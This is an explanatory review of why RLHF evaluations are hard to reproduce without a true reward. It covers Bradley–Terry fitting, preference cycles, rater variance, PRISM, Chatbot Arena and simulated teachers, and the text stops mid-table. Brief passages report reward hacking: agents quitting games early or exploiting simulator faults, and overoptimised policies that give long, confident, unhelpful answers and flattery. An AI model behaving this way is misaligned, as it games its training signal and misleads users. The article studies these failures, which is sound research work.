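# Reproducing evaluations of reinforcement learning from human feedback when there is no ground-truth reward

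## What an RLHF evaluation measures and why the true score is missing

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward. This is easy for a game with a score, but nobody knows how to do it for a household robot or a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and a function that is almost right can do damage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points and others that exploited faults in a simulator.

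Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward function with people's judgements. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns from many such choices. The idea, which most people first encountered through ChatGPT, goes back to 2011, when two groups independently proposed it as "preference-based reinforcement learning". In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train game-playing agents and simulated robots that performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

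Current language models are trained in several stages, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions in the right format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, trains it on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks whose answers a program can check, which gives them an exact score. RLHF is used for goals that nobody can write down, so its developers have no formula for checking the result.

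### The training loop

The system being trained is the policy, a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or answer. The policy first produces behaviour for raters to compare. In a control task, software cuts short segments from a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. In a language task, the policy produces two answers to the same prompt. Raters record which of the two items they prefer, and each record is called a preference label. Developers then fit a reward model to the labels, usually a neural network that gives any behaviour a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, and raters label the new behaviour that the changed policy produces. In control research, this process may repeat many times. Language-model developers generally fit the reward model only once, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

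Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The logarithm of the odds of preferring A to B equals the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B). The probability of preferring A is therefore 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The reward for a trajectory segment is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the labels they collected as probable as possible.

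Training the policy against this score calls for a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift from the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

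Three ways of using preference labels recur throughout the literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the policy in small steps towards the answers that scored well.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels themselves, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, relative to the reference policy.
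- Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained policy contains an implicit reward, so the limits described next also apply to DPO.

### Why preference labels yield no true score

Even a large number of labels does not reveal the missing reward function, which could otherwise be used to judge every method. There are two separate reasons for this.

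The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If we add an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x to any reward function r(x, y), where y is the answer, the amount cancels out of the difference. For example, if one reward model scores two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, and another scores them 102 and 101, both predict that 73% of raters will choose the first answer. We therefore can't tell the two models apart using raters' labels, however many we collect.

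This is harmless for training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

The prompt-dependent offset f(x) limits what an average reward can show in an evaluation. An average of 4.2 on a test set means nothing by itself. It cannot show that a policy handles tax questions better than poetry, or that it beats another laboratory's policy that averages 3.9 under a different reward model. The difference between two policies' averages is meaningful when the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, because f(x) cancels. Even then, the size of the difference depends partly on the raters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing,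 2026) models raters who notice only part of what separates two answers. If they are equally attentive on every pair, the reward learned from their labels is the true reward multiplied by their level of attention, so more attentive raters produce wider gaps for the same answers.

The other reason is that raters disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that applying Bradley–Terry to a crowd of raters assumes every answer has one fixed true utility. In this model, each rater adds a personal bias to that utility and picks the answer with the larger total, but real raters may want different things.

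Three raters can each rank three answers consistently while their majority preferences form a cycle. If the first rater ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then in pairwise comparisons the first and third choose A over B, the first and second choose B over C, and the second and third choose C over A. Condorcet described this pattern in the 1780s.

Now try to find rewards that fit. Odds of 2 to 1 require a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the rewards would have to satisfy

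r(A) − r(B) = 0.69
r(B) − r(C) = 0.69
r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The three left-hand sides add up to 0 because every reward cancels, but the right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, so no three rewards can satisfy all three equations. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make this point with the same probabilities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A fitting program will still return an answer. With equal numbers of each comparison, it gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the raters prefer one option in each pair.

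The cycle also undermines the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one system's answer to a reference system's. If three systems always produced answers like A, B and C, the first would have a win rate of 67% against the second and 33% against the third, so whether it looked good would depend on which one was the reference.

How much this matters depends on what the reward has to reproduce. If it only has to rank each pair of responses as the majority does, then, leaving ties aside, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward must also match the percentage of people who prefer each response in a pair. Xing proves that such a reward exists only if the log odds sum to zero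 around every closed chain of comparisons, and that it is then unique up to an added constant.

A Bradley–Terry fit can therefore rank answers incorrectly even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example of Xing's, A is truly the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Converted to percentages, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, because C's weakness is easy to spot beside B and hard to spot beside A. The majority is right about every pair, but a fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%. Without the comparisons between B and C, a fit to the same raters' labels ranks A first. The "human preference" that a reward model captures thus depends partly on which pairs the researchers chose to collect.

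Evidence on how common cycles are is mixed. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings over three answers are cyclic. They also prove that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, either uniformly or with moderate weights in favour of some answers, so they disagree a good deal. One cycle among hundreds of answers also may not matter.

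The effect is smaller in real votes. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. A cyclic component, which no single reward can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it reached the observed level in fewer than 1% of simulations. The cycles therefore appear to be real, but a single score still describes these votes well. The votes compare whole models and are pooled over many prompts and people, which can itself create cyclic patterns, so the result is only weak evidence of how often raters cycle over answers to one prompt.

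A larger reward model does not solve this problem. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts, the information lost when the model cannot tell some answers apart and the error from preferences that no single score can reconcile. A richer model reduces the first part but tends to increase the second, because it separates answers that a cruder model treats as the same and so exposes cycles, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Some researchers drop the single score and look for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy, an approach called Nash learning from human feedback. This changes the goal of training and still requires a source of preferences.

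An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that one is much worse in a way few raters notice, such as a fluent answer with a buried error. Xing shows that the percentages alone cannot separate the two cases, so more votes of the same kind will not help. Even finding out which answer raters favor takes many labels when they barely notice the difference. If they split 52.5 to 47.5, identifying the favored answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes more than 320 labels by Xing's bound, and halving the raters' attention roughly quadruples that number.

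### Overoptimisation

A reward model fitted to such labels is only an approximation. Overoptimisation is training so hard against a learned reward that its score rises while the quality it stands for falls, typically after improving for a while. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy scores higher on the reward model even for new prompts, but its answers become less useful. Symptoms include long, confident answers that help nobody and flattery of the user.

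Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that shows this separation. They divided a set of preference labels in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model while tracking its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check is useful but incomplete, because both reward models learned from the same pool of labels, so a fault that the raters overlooked would probably raise both scores.

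A policy's score from its own reward model cannot measure its success, because that score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Comparisons between methods also depend on how much each policy was optimised. PPO typically moves a policy much further from its starting point, in KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling does. If one run has passed its peak quality and the other has not reached it, the difference between them mostly reflects how far the researchers optimised each one.

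### Who judges, and what they judge

The trained policy has to be evaluated with something other than the training score, usually human judgment. People therefore serve in an RLHF study both as teachers, whose labels shape the policy, and as judges, who decide whether the result is good. Researchers can fill either role in three ways.

| Source of judgement | As teacher in training | As judge in evaluation |
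|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | People label the policy's new behaviour | People compare the answers of finished systems |
| Simulation | A program or a language model supplies the labels | A language model or a fixed reward model picks the better answer |
| Stored labels | A fixed dataset supplies the comparisons | Comparisons held back from training test the reward model |

The source of training labels and the method of evaluation are independent choices, so a study can train on simulated labels and evaluate with real people, or the reverse. Control benchmarks have a ground-truth reward, a known function that scores behaviour exactly, which most language tasks lack. Researchers can hide this function from the policy during training, use it to simulate a teacher, and then use it to evaluate the trained policy.

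Stored labels are the most limited way to evaluate a policy. Each one records which of two old answers somebody preferred, so they don't cover the new answers that a new policy will write. Researchers can use them to check whether a reward model agrees with past raters, but not to measure directly whether a new policy is better.

Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on benchmarks to the difficulty of reproducible evaluation when there is no ground-truth objective and people are in the loop. Fresh raters also need an interface, answer with a delay, and vary in reliability, which the survey gives as a likely reason why so many studies test new algorithms on simulated feedback. A benchmark fixes the tasks and often the source of feedback, so different groups can at least run the same test. Some benchmarks still use people for the last step, such as the MineRL BASALT competition,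 in which agents attempt Minecraft tasks that the organisers describe only in words, and human judges compare the results in pairs.

The survey also separates evaluating the policy from evaluating the reward model. Policy evaluation measures behaviour, either by the true reward an agent collects or, where no true reward exists, by how people rate its answers. Reward-model evaluation checks whether the learned scores match human preferences. It tests preference learning more directly, but the aim is a good policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model. They recommend using both kinds of evaluation. They also cite 2022 work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward models that had developed alongside one policy could prove ineffective for training a new policy from scratch, so a reward model's quality depends partly on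 which policy will learn from it.

Most of the survey's methods for checking a learned reward require the true reward, which is missing. One trains a policy on the learned reward and measures how much true reward it collects. Another estimates the same quantity from existing data, for cases where letting the policy act would be dangerous. A third computes a distance between two reward functions after removing differences that would not change the ranking of policies, such as a change of scale. This distance measures the learned reward's error only if the other function is the true reward. The remaining option is for a person to inspect the reward function or watch the behaviour it produces.

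### Reproducing and replicating

Whether anyone can repeat an RLHF evaluation depends on what "repeat" means. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question using their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery changed its definitions to agree better with the Academies', as *Stability is Stable* (2023) recounts, so older computing papers may use the words differently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which reports on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, adds two terms. A result is robust if it holds under a different analysis of the same data, and generalisable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change.

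In RLHF the preference labels are part of the data, so a group reproduces a result when it reruns the training with another group's labels and code and gets the same numbers. It replicates the result when it reaches the same conclusion with new raters or new random starting points. Simulated and stored judgements make reproduction easy, and sometimes exact to the last digit. Replication is harder, because rerunning a simulation gives no new information about what people would have preferred. New raters provide that information, but they will never give exactly the same labels as the first group, so researchers who use them have to decide in advance how much disagreement still counts as the same result.

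## Evaluations judged by people

A team repeating a human evaluation can reuse the original prompts and software, but it needs new people, and other things usually change too. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data on how much these changes matter. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. In the opening turn of each conversation, the participant saw up to four models' answers to the same prompt and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100.

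### What changes in a rerun

The most obvious change is in the raters. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each outscored the others, then repeated the ranking on random draws of 100 participants. With 100 people, they could barely separate the top ten models. Rankings also varied by region. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The regional groups are much smaller than the full sample, so some of this movement is probably noise.

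A new panel can judge quite differently from the old one even if the two match on age, gender and other demographic traits. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% once the researchers allowed traits to combine.

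Rankings also depend on the prompts. In PRISM, Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. When raters write their own prompts, changing the panel also changes the prompts. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones.

Instructions affect both what participants ask and how they judge the answers. PRISM participants had to label each conversation in advance as unguided, about their values, or about something controversial, and this choice strongly affected what they asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Even if each rater is consistent, a rerun with a more detailed definition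 would get different votes from the same people.

The interface matters because people may pick A over B in a direct choice and still rate B higher, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. With sliders, researchers must also decide how large a gap between ratings counts as a win. Kirk and colleagues recommend a margin of 5 to 10 points and found that changing the margin reordered the middle of their ranking but left the top and bottom stable.

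Labels gathered during training are also hard to reproduce, because earlier labels affect what later raters see. Suppose two groups run the same training program on a simulated robot, and their first raters disagree about one pair of movements. The two reward models then differ slightly, and the policies learn slightly different behaviour. After a few rounds the groups are labelling different movements, so nobody can compare their labels pair by pair. PRISM has a mild version of this problem. The model that a person scored highest in the opening turn answered the rest of the conversation, so every later score depended on the first ones. To replicate a study that collects labels during training, researchers have to repeat the whole training run.

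### The error of a win rate

Suppose raters prefer a new system's answer to a reference answer on 55% of 805 prompts, the number in the test set of AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that simulates human feedback and checks it against real raters. If the prompts are independent draws, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the one an unlimited supply of prompts would give, is

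√(0.55 × 0.45 / 805) = 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval then runs from 51.6% to 58.4%, and the new system appears to be better.

This calculation treats raters as interchangeable. Some people like long answers and others lose patience with them, so each rater has a personal win rate: the share of prompts on which that person would choose the new system, given enough prompts. If personal win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and five raters take part, the average of the five has a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.24 points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

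√(1.75² + 2.24²) = 2.84 points.

The interval now runs from 49.4% to 60.6% and includes an even split. The 805 judgements from these five people carry about as much information as 307 judgements from 307 different people.

| Prompts | Raters | Error from prompts | Error from raters | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.24 | 2.84 |
| 8,050 | 5 | 0.55 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| 805 | 20 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 2.08 |
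| 805 | 50 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 1.89 |

Using ten times as many prompts helps less than using four times as many raters. Having all five raters judge every prompt does not reduce the rater error either, because they are still the same five people. In a comparison of two new systems, the rater error shrinks if the same raters judge both against the same reference and their leanings affect both systems alike.

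Five raters are also too few to show how much raters differ. If they share the prompts equally, each judges 161, and chance alone would spread their individual win rates by about 3.9 points. Researchers have to subtract this from the observed spread before attributing the rest to taste, and five people give only a very rough estimate of what remains.

By the same arithmetic, two panels of five from this pool, judging the same answers, would typically differ by 3.2 points (2.24 × √2), and by more than 6.2 points about one time in twenty. A rerun result of 50% therefore does not contradict an original result of 55%.

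If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished policy, there is a third squared error, because repeated runs of the same method produce policies of different quality. This term is the variance between runs divided by the number of runs. A study that trains one policy per method cannot estimate it, however many people judge the result.

### Whether raters have preferences to measure

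All of this assumes that a rater has a preference and reports it with some error. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this is always true. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and some misread the task.

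Averaging labels from many people makes sense if each person has a stable opinion plus some random error, and tailoring a system to individuals makes sense if their stable opinions differ. Neither helps if people have no opinion. The researchers conclude that the field should check whether labels reflect preferences before working on better ways to combine them.

The researchers' main evidence comes from PRISM. They searched for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. They narrowed these to 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and model, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache. The researchers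 classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task errors and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

The examples do not show how common the problem is. All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the "57% non-attitudes" figure is a share of the failures, not of all ratings. Of the 136 pairs in the larger set, only 65 had identical answers. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different answers, and a person who scores different answers differently is doing what the task asks.

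A robustness check in the appendix uses a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, and the scores differ by 15 points or more in 55% of them. This rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, as one would expect if most of the pairs are different models' answers to one prompt, shown together so that people could tell them apart. The statement that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs seems to be based on the same pool.

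Kirk and colleagues had already made a fairer check that did not select for disagreement. They found 44 cases (the matching number is a coincidence) in which one person scored identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two related models had produced the same text. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4. On this evidence, scores vary far more between people than within one person's scoring.

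This does not settle the matter, because nearly all of these duplicates appeared side by side, where it is easy to be consistent. Testing whether opinions last would require repeats days apart. Ghafouri and colleagues describe their cases as ratings on separate occasions, but some probably weren't. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from a single model side by side, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's questions about investing was scored 100 and 50. The two copies almost certainly came from the same turn of the same conversation. Someone who scores identical texts on one screen so differently may be careless or may think the task requires a winner, and neither is evidence that an opinion changed over time.

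Their analysis of PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, has a similar problem. Across seven pairs of similar prompts, 240 of 673 comparisons differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers judged one prompt more harmful in four of the pairs, and by the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. The three pairs they considered equivalent are better evidence. Large differences were common there for a change of wording, with 16.7% of comparisons differing by more than 30 points.

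Even this depends on whether the prompts were equivalent, which one researcher decided. Of two prompts about tampering with a nuclear reactor, one asked how to override its controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first had an average harm score of 79.6 and the second 64.7. A gap of 15 points between the averages suggests that many raters scored the second prompt lower, perhaps because they saw a difference that the researcher did not.

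Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five and found that the verdict reversed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they kept only the more consistent half of the raters. It reversed for another 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Together the two counts make 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine both. Verdicts near the midpoint are easy to reverse, and Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline prompts.

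The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. A theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests, and a careful rater who rightly scores them differently looks inconsistent on this measure. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, but this does not show that their verdicts are more valid. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters would produce better reward models.

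If a fifth of all judgements were random, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 58% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%). Random answers therefore shrink differences between systems without reversing them. Systematic reactions to wording, length or screen position are worse, because they can reverse a comparison and adding more raters of the same kind will not remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between two clearly unequal answers are probably stable. Their concern applies mostly to value-laden questions and close calls, and close calls are common in comparisons between strong systems.

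They propose showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, at least 20 items apart and preferably in different sessions. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, 5% repetition adds $250. Estimating one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. A study that includes repeats can report how often its raters contradict themselves, which cannot be measured from the PRISM data.

### Repeating published evaluations

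Researchers in language processing have directly tested whether human evaluations can be repeated. In the ReproHum project, partner laboratories rerun published evaluations with new raters. The project calls these reruns reproductions, but they are replications under the National Academies' definitions.

Anya Belz and colleagues, who organise the project, reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they examined were practical to repeat and came with enough information to do so. They then found that all but one of the experiments they had selected had flaws serious enough to make a faithful repeat of doubtful value. They decided instead to standardise each experiment first and have two laboratories run the standardised version.

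Two repeats of individual evaluations mostly supported the original conclusions. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) had new raters rank three explanations of a fact-checking verdict, one a reference text and two produced by models, by how much of the important information each covered. The numbers differed slightly from the original ones, but the main conclusions held. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated the evaluation of a program that detects missing or added content in translations. It covered only English–German, for which the researchers could find skilled raters, and left out English–Chinese. The new results generally agreed with the original conclusions, but some differed by more than chance would explain, even with good documentation and code from the original team.

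Both repeats matched the original conclusions more closely than the exact figures. The two studies belong to the minority that anyone could repeat, so they probably make the field look more reproducible than it is.

### BASALT: Minecraft tasks with no reward function

Human judges also decide the MineRL BASALT contest. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) contrasts it with its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, where the tasks have known reward functions and agents compete to earn the reward with limited computing and practice. BASALT describes its tasks in words, such as finding a cave or building a house that suits a village, and no program can reliably measure how well an agent has done them.

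The rules also let teams train agents with any kind of human feedback that a contractor who knows Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of extra instruction. This makes it easier for another group to recruit comparable teachers, which it can rarely do when the original laboratory relied on its own staff.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the organisers of the 2022 contest converted the judges' pairwise choices into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for online games. TrueSkill estimates each competitor's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and the changes are larger if the result was unexpected or the estimates were still uncertain. The organisers therefore do not need to compare every pair of agents equally often.

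According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams in the first contest used very different approaches and performed similarly overall, but did well on different tasks. There were only four tasks, so replacing one could have changed the ranking. A replication with new judges and the same tasks would not show how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

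The organisers later released *BEDD* (2023), a collection of human demonstrations and evaluations from the contest. Other groups can use the stored evaluations to recompute the old ranking, but not to place a new agent in it.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects human judgements on a much larger scale, with neither a fixed set of prompts nor a recruited panel. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings by fitting the Bradley–Terry model with one number per language model. It reports the numbers on the scale used in chess, where

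P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

and R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, leaving ties aside, and a reward difference of 1 on the earlier scale equals about 174 points.

Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Kirk and colleagues shuffled their own data and got different rankings from this method. Chatbot Arena avoids the problem by fitting all votes at once. The fit chooses ratings so that each model's number of wins equals the number the formula predicts against the opponents it met. If a model is predicted to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, each win exceeds the prediction by 0.05 and each loss falls short by 0.95, so it takes 19 wins to make up for one loss.

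Surprise losses can decide which model ranks first when the top two are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, was enough. In both, a visitor with a programming question had preferred a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7b, to GPT-4-0125-preview. Without those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview into first place.

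The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing votes at random would have far less effect. The two leading models were also successive versions of the same product, with almost equal ratings. The result is good evidence against announcing a sole winner when the leaders are this close, and it shows that a few careless or malicious visitors could decide first place. It does not suggest that two votes could lift a weak model to the top.

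Selective submission is a bigger problem because it can create large differences in scores. Singh and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon during the study period, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In their simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also submitted multiple private versions to the real site and found an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

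The size of this advantage depends on why the versions score differently. If identical versions each received 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck alone would make their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it would gain about 17 points, and new votes after release would remove that gain. A gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65, which means that either the scores are much noisier or voters actually prefer some versions to others. An advantage based on voters' preferences persists after release. It may reflect a better product, but a company that could test only one version had no chance to find it.

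LMArena, which runs the site, answered that it invites all companies to submit models, and that the process is not unfair to one company because another chooses to run more tests. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that outsiders cannot try. This reply addresses access to testing but not the statistical problem. A company that publishes the best of ten scores will tend to rank above one that publishes its only score, even when their models are equally good.

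Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. In a passage quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they report that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The makers of closed models therefore received more votes and prompts to learn from, which the researchers think encourages them to tune their models to the site's voters instead of improving them generally.

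A model's ranking can depend on the setting in which people judge it. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena using the 14 models that appear in both, sampling 80 comparisons per pair of models from each dataset. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. PRISM participants discussed values and controversies, while Arena visitors often asked about programming. The models in PRISM were also instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The difference in topics or the length limit could explain the result, as could PRISM's more varied panel of participants.

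*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. Data from PRISM offer only limited support for this. Answers with lists scored about 7 points higher and refusals about 9 points lower, but these features, together with length and a few others, explained less than 6% of the variation in scores.

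## Simulated teachers in control tasks

In simulated robotics and video games, a program called a simulated teacher can label pairs of behaviours using the ground-truth reward. This reward is hidden from the learner, and researchers use it to score the finished policy. A simulated teacher labels pairs instantly and without fatigue, but it is an open question whether a method that learns well from it would also learn well from people.

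### Hiding a known reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this design on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Most of their raters were contractors, who read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds. In separate runs, a program that the researchers called a synthetic oracle chose whichever clip had earned more of the hidden reward.

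The researchers had to change the tasks as well as withhold the reward. Many environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the learner a clue about the goal. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the learner had to infer from labels. They also removed the penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards, because the oracle would otherwise have judged clips partly on torque, which human raters cannot see in a video.

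On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Each human-label result in this comparison comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic-label results average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. One of the researchers provided the human labels for two of the robotics tasks. If training runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between one run and an average of five has a standard error of s × √(1 + 1/5), or 1.1s. A gap between human and synthetic labels would have to exceed about 2.1s to be distinguishable from chance.

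Human labels did better than synthetic ones on two tasks. In Ant, which has a four-legged robot, the researchers told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' version was more useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent early in training rarely passes another car by chance, so it can learn little from the true reward. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. In both tasks, people departed from the true reward, yet the policy earned more of it than it did with synthetic labels. A teacher that follows the reward exactly is therefore not an upper limit on how good feedback can be.

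Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, using only synthetic labels. Testing six variants on eight robotics tasks, with five runs each and 700 labels per run, would take 168,000 labels, or about 187 hours of human rating at four seconds a label. One variant collected all its labels at the start of training and did badly. In Pong, its agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys.

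### B-Pref

Most later studies kept the perfect oracle. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that this was unrealistic and built a benchmark around a program called SimTeacher, which can make several kinds of human-like error. It first gives each segment a weighted total

S = Σ γ^(H−t) × r_t

where H is the number of steps in the segment, r_t is the true reward at step t, and γ is a discount that reduces the weight of earlier steps when it is below 1. The chance of preferring segment A to segment B is

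P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × S(A)) / [exp(β × S(A)) + exp(β × S(B))]

where β sets how consistently the program picks the segment with the larger total. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks the larger total. With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to summed reward.

For each pair, SimTeacher runs through these steps:

1. If both segments have a total reward below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
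2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner using the formula above.
4. With probability ε, it reverses the label.

Lee and colleagues define six teachers, each differing from the oracle in one setting. The table shows how each teacher labels a pair in which segment A earns rewards of 5, 0 and 0 over three steps and segment B earns 0, 0 and 4.5.

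| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds) | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 0.62 |
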